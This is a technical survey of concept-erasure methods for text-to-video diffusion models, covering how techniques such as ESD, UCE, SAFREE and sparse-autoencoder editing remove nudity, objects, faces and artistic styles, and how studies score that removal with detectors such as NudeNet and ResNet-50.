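# Concept erasure in text-to-video diffusion models: how sensitive concepts and ordinary objects differ inside the model

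## What is concept erasure, and where in a text-to-video model can it act?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image or video generator, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, called the target concept, even when a user asks for it by name. In text-to-video diffusion models, researchers have targeted both harmless concepts, such as parachutes, and sensitive ones, such as nudity. These models turn a written prompt into a short clip by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

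It is an open question whether a text-to-video model represents a parachute and a naked body in the same way. If it does, one technique applied at one place in the model should remove either. If not, a method that works on parachutes may fail on nudity, the concept people actually want removed. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* that the model represents the two differently, and that an early layer is suited to erasing the parachute and a late layer to erasing nudity. To judge that claim, we need to know roughly how a model turns words into frames and which part of it "layer" refers to.

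### What researchers remove, and why

Experiments use four kinds of target. Xie and colleagues erase ten everyday objects (including a chain saw, a French horn and a golf ball), nudity, the faces of five public figures, and the styles of five artists from Caravaggio to Andy Warhol. There is no practical need to remove the everyday objects from a video model, but they are convenient for testing because an image classifier can recognize them and they are uncontroversial.

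*VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the concerns behind the remaining targets: artists fear that a generator will copy their style without permission, deepfake videos of celebrities can manipulate public opinion, and users can make explicit material. *CleanVideo* (2026) covers nudity, styles and objects, while *EraseSAE* (2026) covers nudity and celebrity identities. Explicit content is the only target all four papers share. In this literature, "sensitive" or "safety-related" concepts mostly means nudity, and there is much less evidence about violence or other harmful content.

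A developer could instead delete the offending material from the training data and retrain the model, but Xu and colleagues consider this often impractical because of the computation required. *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025), the report on Alibaba's open video models, describes training on billions of images and videos, and at that scale retraining for each artist who objects is infeasible.

Filtering the data before the first training run takes less compute. The Wan Team did this, scoring all its training data with an internal safety model and removing inappropriate content, but that does not seem to have been enough. Xie and colleagues found nudity in 67.3% of the frames that an unmodified Wan2.2-5B, a later model of the same family with five billion weights, produced in their nudity test. The Wan Team's report describes the earlier Wan2.1, so the filter may have changed in between. Xie and colleagues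 also tested CogVideoX-2B, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. It showed nudity somewhat less often, in 56.1% of frames, even though *CogVideoX* (Yang, Teng and colleagues, 2024) lists video filters against re-edited clips, shaky footage, lectures and screen recordings without mentioning nudity. The two models differ in too many other ways for this result to count against filtering in general.

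Developers also want some of the knowledge that others want removed. The Wan Team trained its captioning model to recognise celebrities, using images of thousands of people, then used it to caption the generator's training images and videos. A generator trained on captions containing names will probably learn to match names to faces.

### From prompt to frames

When a user asks Wan2.2-5B for a stunt performer with a parachute over a desert, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then enter the text encoder, a language model that processes the prompt before any video exists. CogVideoX uses Google's T5 as its text encoder, and Wan uses umT5, a multilingual relative. Each token's vector holds 4,096 numbers in the configurations that *BLADE* (2025) gives for Wan2.1-1.3B and CogVideoX-5B, which belong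 to the same families as the two models in the erasure experiments.

The encoder is a stack of 24 blocks, each of which is one layer of a transformer. A block adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector, through a mechanism called attention, then transforms each vector separately and adds the result to what came in. Each vector keeps the same number of entries throughout. The vector at "parachute" also keeps its place in the row, but its content changes from block to block, and by the later blocks it may also reflect the performer and the desert. Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular prompt, while weights are the numbers it learned in training and are the same for every prompt.

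The last block outputs a final vector for each token, and these vectors are the only information about the prompt that the second network, the denoiser, receives.

The denoiser works on a compressed version of the video rather than its pixels, and a separate network can later expand this version into frames. According to the Wan2.2-5B model card (Wan, 2025), the compression is fourfold in time and, after the model groups neighbouring positions into patches, 32-fold in both height and width. Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second and 1280 by 704 pixels become roughly 27,000 patches, each with its own vector.

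Generation starts with pure noise in every patch. During training, Wan's denoiser saw mixtures of noise x₀ and real video x₁,

x_t = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀, with t between 0 and 1,

and learned to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction that leads from the noise to the video. When generating, the model predicts this direction, takes a small step along it, predicts again from the new position, and carries on in this way for about 50 steps.

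The prompt comes in through attention from video to text. In each block of Wan's denoiser, every patch has a query vector q, and every text token i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The block compares the query with each key and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query. The patch then receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ aᵢvᵢ. A patch high in the sky might put 0.6 of its weight on "parachute" and spread the rest over the other words, and so drift towards a canopy. If an erasure method has already stripped the concept out of the text vectors, the patch finds nothing there to fetch.

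In CogVideoX, Yang and colleagues join the text vectors and the video patches into a single sequence in which every element attends to every other. The text vectors therefore keep changing inside the denoiser, whereas all of Wan's blocks use the same fixed text vectors.

### Classifier-free guidance

Video models usually follow the prompt more forcefully than the denoiser's plain prediction would. The technique behind this is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade variety among samples for quality. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 took it up, as *Generative Models* (2026) recounts, and so did Wan. In training, the network now and then gets an empty prompt in place of the real one, so it learns to predict both with and without text. At each generation step it makes both predictions,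 and the sampler combines them:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

Here ε(c) is the prediction with prompt c, ε(∅) is the prediction with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) · ε(c) − w · ε(∅), so s = 1 + w. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, at s = 1 the result is ε(c), and values above 1 amplify the difference between the two predictions. *BLADE* lists a scale of 5 for Wan2.1-1.3B and 6 for CogVideoX-5B.

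Suppose the model's prediction for one number in one patch is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At a guidance scale of 5, the guided value is 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70. If an erasure method weakens the parachute in the text vectors so that the prediction with the prompt is only 0.22, the guided value becomes 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30, the same value the unedited prompt would produce at a scale of 1. The method has removed four fifths of the prompt's effect, but guidance has multiplied the remaining fifth back to the prompt's original, unamplified strength. Small remnants of a concept therefore affect the output of these models more than their size in the text vectors suggests.

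### Where a method can act, and two meanings of depth

A method can act at several points along this path. It can rewrite the prompt, alter activations in the text encoder or the denoiser while they run, steer the combined prediction at each step, or retrain the weights of either network. Retraining stores the removal in the model file, whereas an edit to activations lasts only while whoever runs the model keeps the extra component attached.

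Depth is a separate matter from location, and means how far along a stack of blocks the method acts. A text-to-video model has two such stacks, so "a deep layer" can mean a late block of either the text encoder or the denoiser. Block 18 of the encoder is about three quarters of the way through processing the prompt, before the denoiser has begun generating the video. Block 18 of CogVideoX-2B's 30-block denoiser is a little past the middle of a network that is already shaping the picture, and it runs again at every step. The two stacks also differ in how much computation they need. The encoder runs once per prompt, while a denoiser with 30 blocks, 50 steps and two predictions per step makes 3,000 block passes for one clip.

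Xie and colleagues intervene on blocks of the T5-type text encoder, and their plots of the two concepts and the layer numbers they report also refer to those blocks. Their abstract, however, begins with a statement about diffusion transformers, the type of network that serves as the denoiser.

The Wan Team kept the text encoder frozen when training Wan2.1 and adjusted only the denoiser. If Wan2.2 was trained the same way, the depth at which "parachute" stands out in its text encoder, umT5, results from that encoder's training on text, not from footage of parachutes. A finding about encoder depth is then about how a language model represents a description, and it would take separate evidence to show whether it also applies to the denoiser, which makes the images.

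### Prompt pairs, entanglement and sparse autoencoders

To locate a concept among the thousands of numbers in a model's activations, researchers use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the concept is present. Xie and colleagues had a language model write their pairs. In one, the first prompt describes a stunt performer with a parachute over a desert landscape, and the second keeps the performer, desert, motion blur and backlighting but omits the parachute. Any difference in activations that is consistent across many pairs may represent the concept.

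The wording of the second prompt affects the findings. For Van Gogh, the second prompt replaces his style with Caravaggio's instead of leaving style out, so the comparison is between two painters' styles rather than between Van Gogh's style and plain footage. For nudity, the second prompt could similarly describe a clothed person or not mention clothes.

In practice, concepts overlap, and the sharing of internal features between the target and concepts that should stay is called entanglement. Naked and clothed bodies both have limbs, skin, posture and a face, and Xie and colleagues describe nudity as "deeply entangled with human structure". Suppose an ordinary clothed person has the activation (1, 0) and nudity points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with it. Removing everything along the nudity direction subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48).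 The clothed person loses over a third of the component that represented a person, although the prompt never mentioned nudity. If nudity pointed along (0, 1) instead, the person's activation would not change. Objects can be entangled too, as a parachute presumably is with kites and paragliders.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a small extra network, unrelated to the text encoder, which rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes

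f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of h by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value in f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total size of f, which pushes most features to zero for any given input. The dictionary that Xie and colleagues train has 131,072 features, or 32 for every number in a vector of 4,096.

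With a dictionary of only four features, the encoder might compute 2.1, −0.7, 0.3 and −1.4. ReLU sets the two negative values to 0, so the decoder rebuilds h as 2.1 times the first direction plus 0.3 times the third. If the first feature responds to parachutes and the third to deserts, subtracting 2.1 times the first direction from h removes the parachute and keeps the desert.

Real features may not match concepts a person would name, because this training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. One feature might respond to bare skin on swimmers and babies as well as in pornography. Subtracting it to remove pornography would also damage videos of swimmers and babies.

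## How do existing methods remove a concept from a video model?

Sparse autoencoders are a recent addition. The first erasure methods, which researchers built in 2022 and 2023 for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, were simpler. They used either the denoiser's own predictions or the matrices through which text enters the denoiser. Most video methods still adapt one of these two approaches.

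### Origins in image generators

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images even for prompts that did not ask for them. Its method adds a third prediction to classifier-free guidance, based on a text describing the unwanted content, and uses it to steer sampling away from that content. The model's weights don't change, so anyone who runs the model can remove the extra prediction.

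Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, moved this steering into the weights. Their method, ESD, needs no images, only the name of the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the denoiser and trains a second copy until its prediction for the concept c matches

ε*(x_t) − η · [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t)]

where ε* is the frozen copy's prediction, x_t is a partly denoised image and η sets the strength. The bracket holds the change that the word "parachute" makes to the prediction, and the minus sign reverses it. If the frozen copy predicts 0.20 for one number without the word and 0.30 with it, the new target at η = 1 is 0.10. After a thousand training steps, the word should push the picture away from parachutes about as hard as it used to pull it towards them.

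In their method, ESD, Gandikota and colleagues retrained different weights for different kinds of concept. For an artist's style, they changed only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, because the removal should take effect when a prompt names the artist. For nudity and objects, they changed the other layers, which contribute to a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. ESD therefore separated styles from other concepts but grouped nudity with ordinary objects such as parachutes. On 4,703 test prompts, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. A classifier recognised a parachute in 98.0% of the images meant to show one before erasure and 23.8% afterwards. In some images, only the ribs of the canopy were missing.

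*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced UCE, which needs no training at all. It edits the cross-attention matrices that turn each text vector c into keys and values, and computes a new matrix W that gives the target concept the output v* of a harmless substitute and changes other outputs as little as possible. The user supplies the concepts to erase, their substitutes and a set of concepts to protect, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) sets out. With no protected concepts, the solution is

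W = (Σ v*ᵢcᵢᵀ + λW_old)(Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how closely W stays to the old matrix. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which still runs both ESD and UCE as baselines, sets λ to 0.5. With that value and a single concept vector of length 1, the formula gives Wc = (v* + 0.5 · W_old c) / 1.5. Two thirds of the concept's new output comes from the substitute and one third from the old matrix, while a text vector at right angles to c keeps its old output exactly. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, timed this edit at about one second, against some 4,500 seconds for ESD.

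### What video adds

UCE is hard to apply to several newer video models because it edits cross-attention layers, which those models lack. CogVideoX and Tencent's HunyuanVideo, for example, process text and video together in one attention operation. *T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such edits are incompatible with recent designs. This objection does not apply to Wan, whose denoiser still receives the prompt through separate cross-attention layers.

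Attention in a video denoiser also links frames to one another. Older models such as AnimateDiff do this by adding temporal layers to an image generator, while the joint attention in CogVideoX spans the whole clip. If an edit removes a parachute from most frames but misses a few, attention to the missed frames can bring it back in the others at the next denoising step. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes drift and accumulating errors of this sort in longer clips. An edit whose strength jumps between neighbouring frames can also make the video flicker, even if each frame looks fine alone.

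A concept may appear in only part of a clip, such as a parachute that opens in the third second. *CleanVideo* also tracked concepts through the denoising steps and found that they were absent at first, formed gradually, and occupied different regions in different frames at the same step. An edit confined to one fixed region would miss parts of the concept and damage other content. *CleanVideo* counted a clip as a failure if any sampled frame showed the target object. By this measure, its own method failed on 8% to 17% of clips, depending on the video model, and the method of Ye and colleagues failed on 28% to 36%.

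### Changing the prompt or the guidance

Negative prompting is the simplest method in use. The user names the unwanted concept in a second prompt, and the sampler puts the prediction for that prompt where classifier-free guidance would have the empty one:

ε̃ = ε(neg) + s · (ε(c) − ε(neg))

In the earlier example, a prediction of 0.30 for the real prompt became 0.70 at a guidance scale of 5. If the model predicts 0.28 for the negative prompt "parachute", the result is 0.28 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.38, which removes most of the push towards a parachute. But if the model predicts 0.30 for both prompts, the difference between them is zero and the result is 0.30 at any scale. The sampler then follows the prediction for the concept it should avoid. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker can write prompts that exploit this.

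Yoon and colleagues instead edit the text vectors once the encoder has produced them. Their method, SAFREE, starts from a few phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The vectors of these phrases form the columns of a matrix C, and all their weighted sums make up an unsafe subspace. SAFREE then masks the prompt's tokens one at a time, averages the vectors of those that remain, and measures how far the average p̄ lies from the subspace:

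dᵢ = ‖(I − P) p̄₋ᵢ‖, with P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

SAFREE masks each token in the prompt in turn and measures how far the average embedding of the remaining tokens is from the unsafe subspace. If masking "naked" increases this distance, the word was moving the prompt closer to the subspace. SAFREE flags a token when the distance with it masked is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens.

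The method removes each flagged vector's component in the unsafe subspace. A second projection then moves the remainder back into the space spanned by the prompt's own masked averages, so that the denoiser receives something close to an ordinary prompt. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing flagged tokens with empty ones, which also suppressed nudity but produced worse images.

SAFREE applies the edited vectors for only some of the denoising steps. The number is

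t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)), rounded,

where the cosine compares the original prompt with its projected version. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the formula as printed always gives between 5 and 9 steps. In a run of 50, the original prompt, with "naked" intact, drives at least 41. If the edited steps come first, they may settle the composition, but later steps can still put the concept back. During the edited steps SAFREE also weakens coarse features in the denoiser that are stronger under the edited prompt than under the original.

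Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on CogVideoX-5B and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge 16 frames per clip. For prompts about sexual content, the share of unsafe clips fell from 75.75% to 30.30%. The drop was smaller for violence, from 80.12% to 59.03%, and smallest for racism, from 73.33% to 64.44%. Sexual content may have a narrower vocabulary than the other two, which would suit a method that looks for words associated with a concept.

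Video services often have a language model expand what the user types into a longer prompt, and Ye and colleagues argue that the added detail makes prompt editing much less effective. One reason may be that each token in a long prompt has little effect on SAFREE's test. In a prompt of 200 tokens, each token contributes half a percent of the average, so masking one may not shift the distance by the required 1%.

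VideoEraser, Xu and colleagues' own method, begins with almost the same test and projection as SAFREE. Its formula finally projects the flagged words onto a single direction, that of the prompt's average vector, whereas SAFREE projects them onto a space that can have as many directions as the prompt has tokens. In VideoEraser, every flagged word therefore becomes a multiple of the average and loses whatever else it meant.

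The second stage of VideoEraser changes the guidance:

ε̃ = ε(∅) + s · [(ε(p′) − ε(∅)) − μ · (ε(e) − ε(∅))]

Here p′ is the edited prompt, e names the target concept, and μ sets how hard the sampler pushes away from it. The formula starts from the empty prompt's prediction, so a prompt that matches the target does not cancel the guidance, as it would in negative prompting. μ rises over the denoising steps, which protects the early layout. It is also proportional to the difference between the predictions for p′ and e, averaged over all frames, so every frame gets the same push and the clip should flicker less. However, in the printed formula μ falls to zero as the two predictions converge, which would make the push weakest for the prompts closest to the target. The method works in tests, so the code may keep μ above some minimum.

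Xu and colleagues tested VideoEraser's two stages, the text edit and the guidance, separately and together on AnimateDiff. The target concept appeared in 73.85% of outputs without erasure, 48.39% with the text edit alone, 11.85% with the guidance alone and 3.86% with both. The text edit, which changes the encoder's final output, was less effective than the guidance and did more harm to unrelated concepts. A different edit to the text vectors, or one at an earlier block, might do better. Xu and colleagues also report that VideoEraser removes concrete things such as a celebrity's face more completely than broad concepts such as nudity or an artist's style.

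### Changing the weights

Ye and colleagues extended ESD to video. Their training target has the same form but uses the direction from noise to video instead of the noise. They insert a small linear layer, called an adapter, after every attention layer of the denoiser and train only the adapters.

A direct copy of ESD failed in an instructive way. After training on the bare phrase "beagle dog", the model still produced good beagles when the prompt put the dog on a grassy lawn. Ye and colleagues therefore had an uncensored version of Meta's language model Llama 3 write detailed prompts around the concept, and trained on videos made from those. That creates a new risk, since the model may also unlearn lawns. To limit it, they look up which video patches attend most to the words "beagle dog" and turn these into a mask M. Training then penalises the adapters' output o outside the mask, averaged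 over the L attention layers:

(1/L) Σ ‖o ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Changes to the dog add nothing to this penalty and changes to the lawn do.

A further term keeps the model's predictions for a neighbouring concept, such as "person" when the target is nudity, close to the original ones. Ye and colleagues added it for HunyuanVideo, where erasing one concept had damaged many others. On their own nudity prompts, their method reduced the share of frames with nudity from 78.08% to 12.73%, compared with 48.37% for SAFREE. Fan and colleagues, who propose a competing method, report that the main subject sometimes disappears along with the target.

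Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, avoid training. They run the model on five pairs of inputs, such as "a naked woman with blonde hair" and "a woman with blonde hair", optionally with images, and record the activations at one layer. The average difference within the pairs is the refusal vector r. Subtracting r from every activation would shift harmless content as well, so they remove only the part of an activation x that points along r:

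x̃ = x − λ⟨x, r̂⟩r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1 this is the same calculation that earlier cost the clothed person over a third of an activation, because nudity and people share a direction. Facchiano and colleagues try to reduce the overlap with contrastive principal component analysis, a technique that looks for directions that vary a lot across the unsafe–safe differences and little across neutral prompts about dogs or trees. They keep a few such directions and carry out the subtraction within them.

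Because the subtraction is linear, it can be multiplied into the weight matrix of the next layer. This leaves no extra component for a user to remove and doesn't slow generation. In tests on the video models Open-Sora and ZeroScope with two safety benchmarks, the reported average reductions in unsafe output were 36.3% and 58.2%, so much of it remained. Five pairs are also a small sample of what nudity can look like.

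Fan and colleagues return to training, and concentrate on the conflict between removing one thing and keeping the rest. Their method, EraseAnything++, targets transformers that learn the straight path from noise to video, such as Open-Sora. It adds small low-rank matrices to the existing weights and trains those. At each training step, let g_e be the update that would best remove the target and g_p the one that would best preserve everything else. The method uses

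d = g_e + λg_p, with λ = (−g_p · g_e − tolerance) / ‖g_p‖²

and sets λ to zero when the formula gives a negative number. Suppose g_e = (1, −1) and g_p = (0, 1). The second entries conflict. With no tolerance, λ is 1 and the update becomes (1, 0), which leaves the preserved content alone. With a tolerance of 0.2, λ is 0.8 and the update is (1, −0.2), so training may do a little damage for the sake of removal. Fan and colleagues allow this because training can stall when the two goals oppose each other directly. They also use an approximation that avoids computing both updates separately.

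For video, Fan and colleagues first erase the concept in selected reference frames, then enforce the change across the other frames in later transformer layers to counter drift. The method protects only the concepts included in g_p. Choosing these concepts is harder with T5 than with the text encoders of older image models. Fan and colleagues find that T5's vectors depend so much on the whole sentence that standard similarity scores don't reliably show which concepts are unrelated, so they have a language model choose instead.

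### Changing activations inside the denoiser

*CleanVideo* leaves the original weights alone and trains small modules inside the denoiser's transformer blocks. Each module changes an activation h only along a few fixed directions, four of them in CogVideoX-2B and twelve in the larger models:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(g ⊙ (Ah + b − Rh))

The rows of R are the fixed directions, so Rh gives the activation's current components along them. Ah + b gives the components that should replace them. The module learns these replacements from pairs such as "naked woman swimming in a pool at sunset" and "woman in swimsuit swimming in a pool at sunset". The gate g ranges from 0, for no change, to 1, for full replacement.

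The gate is the product of three learned factors between 0 and 1: a visual factor that depends on the visual features at that place in the clip, a step factor that depends on the denoising step, and a text factor that depends on the prompt. If all three are 0.9, the gate is 0.73; if one drops to 0.1, the gate falls to 0.08. A prompt about a woman lying on a beach may raise the text factor, but the gate should stay close to 0 if no nudity is emerging in the picture. In measurements over 50 steps, the text factor levelled off around step 15 on harmful prompts, the visual factor rose gradually as the concept took shape, and the step factor rose sharply late on. On harmless prompts, the gate stayed below 0.035.

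Disabling the factors one at a time showed that the text factor mattered most for Van Gogh's style, while the visual factor mattered most for a chain saw and for nudity. Without the visual factor, the share of HunyuanVideo clips with nudity rose from 7.5% to 9.8%. This increase is small, and the nudity test used a different video model from the other two tests. Still, the result resembles ESD's division, which groups nudity with objects and separates both from styles.

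Some of *CleanVideo*'s comparisons with other methods deserve little weight. For seven of ten object classes, its detection rates for unmodified CogVideoX-2B equal, after rounding, those that Xu and colleagues had published for AnimateDiff, a different model. It also wrongly describes SAFREE, proposed by Yoon and colleagues, as suppressing activations in attention layers. *CleanVideo*'s own method needs a natural substitute for whatever it removes, and an attacker who can take out its modules gets the original model back.

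*EraseSAE* locates the concept with a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes the activations of one denoiser layer in the first of the method's three stages. An ordinary sparse autoencoder handles each vector separately, so *EraseSAE* uses convolutions to process adjacent positions together. It also splits the dictionary into one part for the target concepts and another for the scene around them. During training, attention maps show roughly where the concept is, and the scene part must reconstruct only what lies outside that region. A penalty on changes in the scene features between consecutive frames counters flicker. Adding the penalty raised structural similarity to the unedited video from 47.37 to 65.69 on a scale of 100, while the nudity rate fell only slightly, from 8.09% to 7.13%.

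Next comes attribution, which runs once per concept before any user sends a prompt. For each feature, *EraseSAE* compares its average activation μ on the target with its highest average on anything else, μ_base, and computes

score = μ · max(0, log(μ / μ_base))

A feature that averages 2.0 on nudity and at most 0.5 elsewhere scores 2 × log 4 = 2.77. A feature that averages 3.0 on nudity and 2.9 on the background scores only 0.10, although it responds more strongly to nudity than the first. The method also discards features that fire too rarely across examples of the target.

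During generation the chosen features produce a new mask at every denoising step, and the mask follows the concept as it moves from frame to frame. The erasure itself uses guidance:

ε̂ = ε(pos) − s · (ε(pos) − ε(neg)) ⊙ M_t

where ε(pos) is the prediction for the user's prompt, ε(neg) the one for a safe alternative, and M_t the mask. Outside the mask nothing changes. Inside it, at s = 1, the safe alternative's prediction replaces the user's.

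An ablation on HunyuanVideo tested whether guidance is necessary. The unmodified model had a nudity rate of 68.13%. Subtracting the nudity features directly, the obvious use of a sparse autoencoder, lowered it only to 51.30%. Setting all activations inside the mask to zero lowered it to 6.56% but reduced similarity to the original video to 53.51. Masked guidance lowered the rate almost as much, to 7.13%, with a similarity of 65.69. The features could therefore be used to locate nudity, but subtracting them reduced the nudity rate by only about a quarter, presumably because other parts of the activation, or other layers, carried enough of the concept to restore it. Xie and colleagues apply their sparse autoencoder earlier, before there is a picture from which the denoiser could recover the concept.

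### Running time

Two papers timed several of these methods, and their results differ widely. The table shows how much time each method added compared with the unmodified model.

| Method | Added time in *CleanVideo* | Added time in *EraseSAE*, on CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 14% | 1% |
| SAFREE | 49% | 3% |
| VideoEraser | 33% | 12% |
| T2VUnlearning | 21% | 2% |
| CleanVideo | 9% | – |
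| EraseSAE | – | 1% |

Negative prompting should add almost no computing time to a model that already makes two predictions per step, because it only changes the text used for one of them. The 14% overhead probably reflects how the test ran the method. Xu and colleagues report a 40% overhead for VideoEraser and say parallel computation can remove it. On HunyuanVideo, negative prompting and EraseSAE both nearly double the time per frame, from 3.55 seconds to 6.95 and 6.97 respectively, because each adds a second prediction.

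### The choice of layer

Negative prompting, VideoEraser and SAFREE's text edit involve no choice of depth, because they work on the encoder's finished output or the denoiser's finished prediction. ESD and UCE change a chosen type of layer throughout the network. Ye and colleagues put an adapter after every attention layer. CleanVideo's gate takes the position in the clip, the denoising step and the prompt as inputs, but not depth.

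Two of the video methods look for a suitable layer, both in the denoiser. Facchiano and colleagues treat the choice of layer as a setting to tune. *EraseSAE* probes for a layer that represents the target richly and has little influence on the video's overall structure, but does not specify which layer it chose. There are precedents in image models. LocoEdit edits only the layers and attention heads most responsible for a concept, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). AdvUnlearn, a variant of ESD, was tested on layers in both the text encoder and the denoiser, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) notes that erasure in the text encoder was the most robust to adversarial prompts. CLEAR, by Xie and colleagues, chooses the text-encoder block separately for each concept.

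## How is removal measured, and can scores for nudity and objects be compared?

The case for CLEAR depends on how researchers score removal, because choosing a separate block for each concept is only worthwhile if it removes concepts better. The usual measure is the generation rate, the percentage of generated frames in which a detector still finds the target concept. If a model makes 20 clips of 25 frames each and the detector finds a parachute in 285 of the 500 frames, the rate is 57%.

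A low rate does not show that a model still works, because one that produced only grey frames would score a perfect 0%. Xu and colleagues therefore also ask whether a method preserves unrelated concepts, picture quality and smooth motion, whether it withstands adversarial prompts, and whether it works on different video models.

### The detectors

For objects, the detector is an image classifier. CLEAR doesn't name it, but it is almost certainly ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *PROBE*, a study by the same three researchers of whether erased concepts can be recovered (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026), uses ResNet-50 and reports the same object rates for the unmodified CogVideoX-2B. Under the top-1 rule, a frame counts as showing a parachute if "parachute" receives the highest probability of any class. Under the looser top-5 rule, "parachute" need only be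 among the five highest.

Top-1 accuracy is a strict test. The unmodified CogVideoX-2B scores 9.4% for cassette players by top-1 and 39.7% by top-5. ImageNet has a separate class for tape players, so the classifier can easily rank another class first even when the video shows a recognisable cassette deck.

Most of the video studies measure nudity with NudeNet, which detects body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score. A frame counts as nude if any label on a chosen list scores above a chosen threshold, and the list and threshold vary widely across studies of image generators. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.45 for one image model and 0.6 for another, to match earlier work on each. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and counts only genitals,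 the anus and female breasts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 but also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a clothed person with bare feet could count as nude. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because NudeNet produces too many false positives at lower thresholds.

The CLEAR paper, *PROBE*, *EraseSAE* and Ye and colleagues all describe their nudity tests without giving a threshold. Ye and colleagues count a frame if it has any "nudity-related tag". *PROBE* lists NudeNet's detections by body part, and for the unmodified CogVideoX-2B more than half of them (2,381 of 4,335) are armpits, bellies or feet. It is unclear whether these count towards the nudity rate. If they do, a video of a woman in a swimsuit could be counted as nudity, even though *CleanVideo* trains its modules to replace nudity with swimsuits.

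Nudity detectors can raise frequent false alarms after erasure. *VisualErase* (2026), a study of image generators, tested its own erased model with two attacks. NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, flagged 19.5% of attempts as successful for one attack and 30.5% for the other, but a stricter test for recognisable anatomy found no successes. The stricter test had missed 4 of 19 real cases on a labelled set, so a few of the flagged images may have been explicit.

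Human judges don't always agree with NudeNet. In *PROBE*, negative prompting on Wan2.2-5B lowered the nudity rate measured by NudeNet from 67.3% to 56.1%, but the average human score for nudity rose from 1.25 to 1.52. The judges agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.34, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

For faces, the score measures similarity rather than a share of frames. A face-recognition network, ArcFace, turns a generated face and a reference photograph into vectors a and b, and the score is their cosine similarity, a · b / (‖a‖‖b‖). Xie and colleagues take negative scores as a sign that the model is steering away from the person, but a score near zero already means that the two faces have little in common. *EraseSAE* instead reports how often a celebrity detector recognises the person, so its figures for celebrities can't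 be compared with the similarity scores.

### Rates before erasure, and the residual share

Even with a perfect detector, raw rates would mislead, because models draw some things much more reliably than others. In the CLEAR paper's tests, the unmodified Wan2.2-5B scores 100% for golf balls, 89.6% for parachutes, 67.3% for nudity, 23.6% for English springers (a breed of spaniel) and 4.8% for tench (a freshwater fish), so an erasure method has almost no tench to remove. Wan may not have learned to draw tench, since its tench clips also match their prompts the least well of the ten objects.

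Negative prompting raised the tench rate from 4.8% to 13.8%, but this is probably weak evidence that it makes removal worse. The published rates are consistent with a test of 20 clips per object and 25 frames per clip, in which case 4.8% is 24 frames and 13.8% is 69. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the 24 frames could all come from one clip and the 69 from three.

A fairer comparison divides the rate after erasure by the rate before it, which gives the residual share, the fraction of the original rate that remains. T2VUnlearning, the method of Ye and colleagues, reduced nudity from 67.3% of Wan's frames to 18.6%, a residual share of 28%, and English springers from 23.6% to 15.2%, a residual share of 64%. It removed nearly three quarters of the nudity but only about a third of the dogs, although the rates after erasure alone suggest that it removed the dogs slightly better.

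The table gives residual shares calculated from the rates Xie and colleagues report for three existing methods on Wan2.2-5B. Each value in the average column is the average rate after erasure divided by the average rate before, so tench has little influence on it.

| Method | Parachute | English springer | Tench | Average of ten objects | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompting | 96% | 130% | 288% | 88% | 82% |
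| SAFREE | 55% | 71% | 25% | 45% | 72% |
| T2VUnlearning | 64% | 64% | 54% | 40% | 28% |

Whether nudity is harder to remove than an object therefore depends on the method. SAFREE, which edits the text vectors, leaves much more of the nudity than of the average object, while T2VUnlearning, which trains adapters in the denoiser, leaves less of the nudity than of the average object. A single object, such as the parachute, can't represent all objects because the results vary greatly between them. T2VUnlearning leaves 1% of the golf balls and 90% of the gas pumps.

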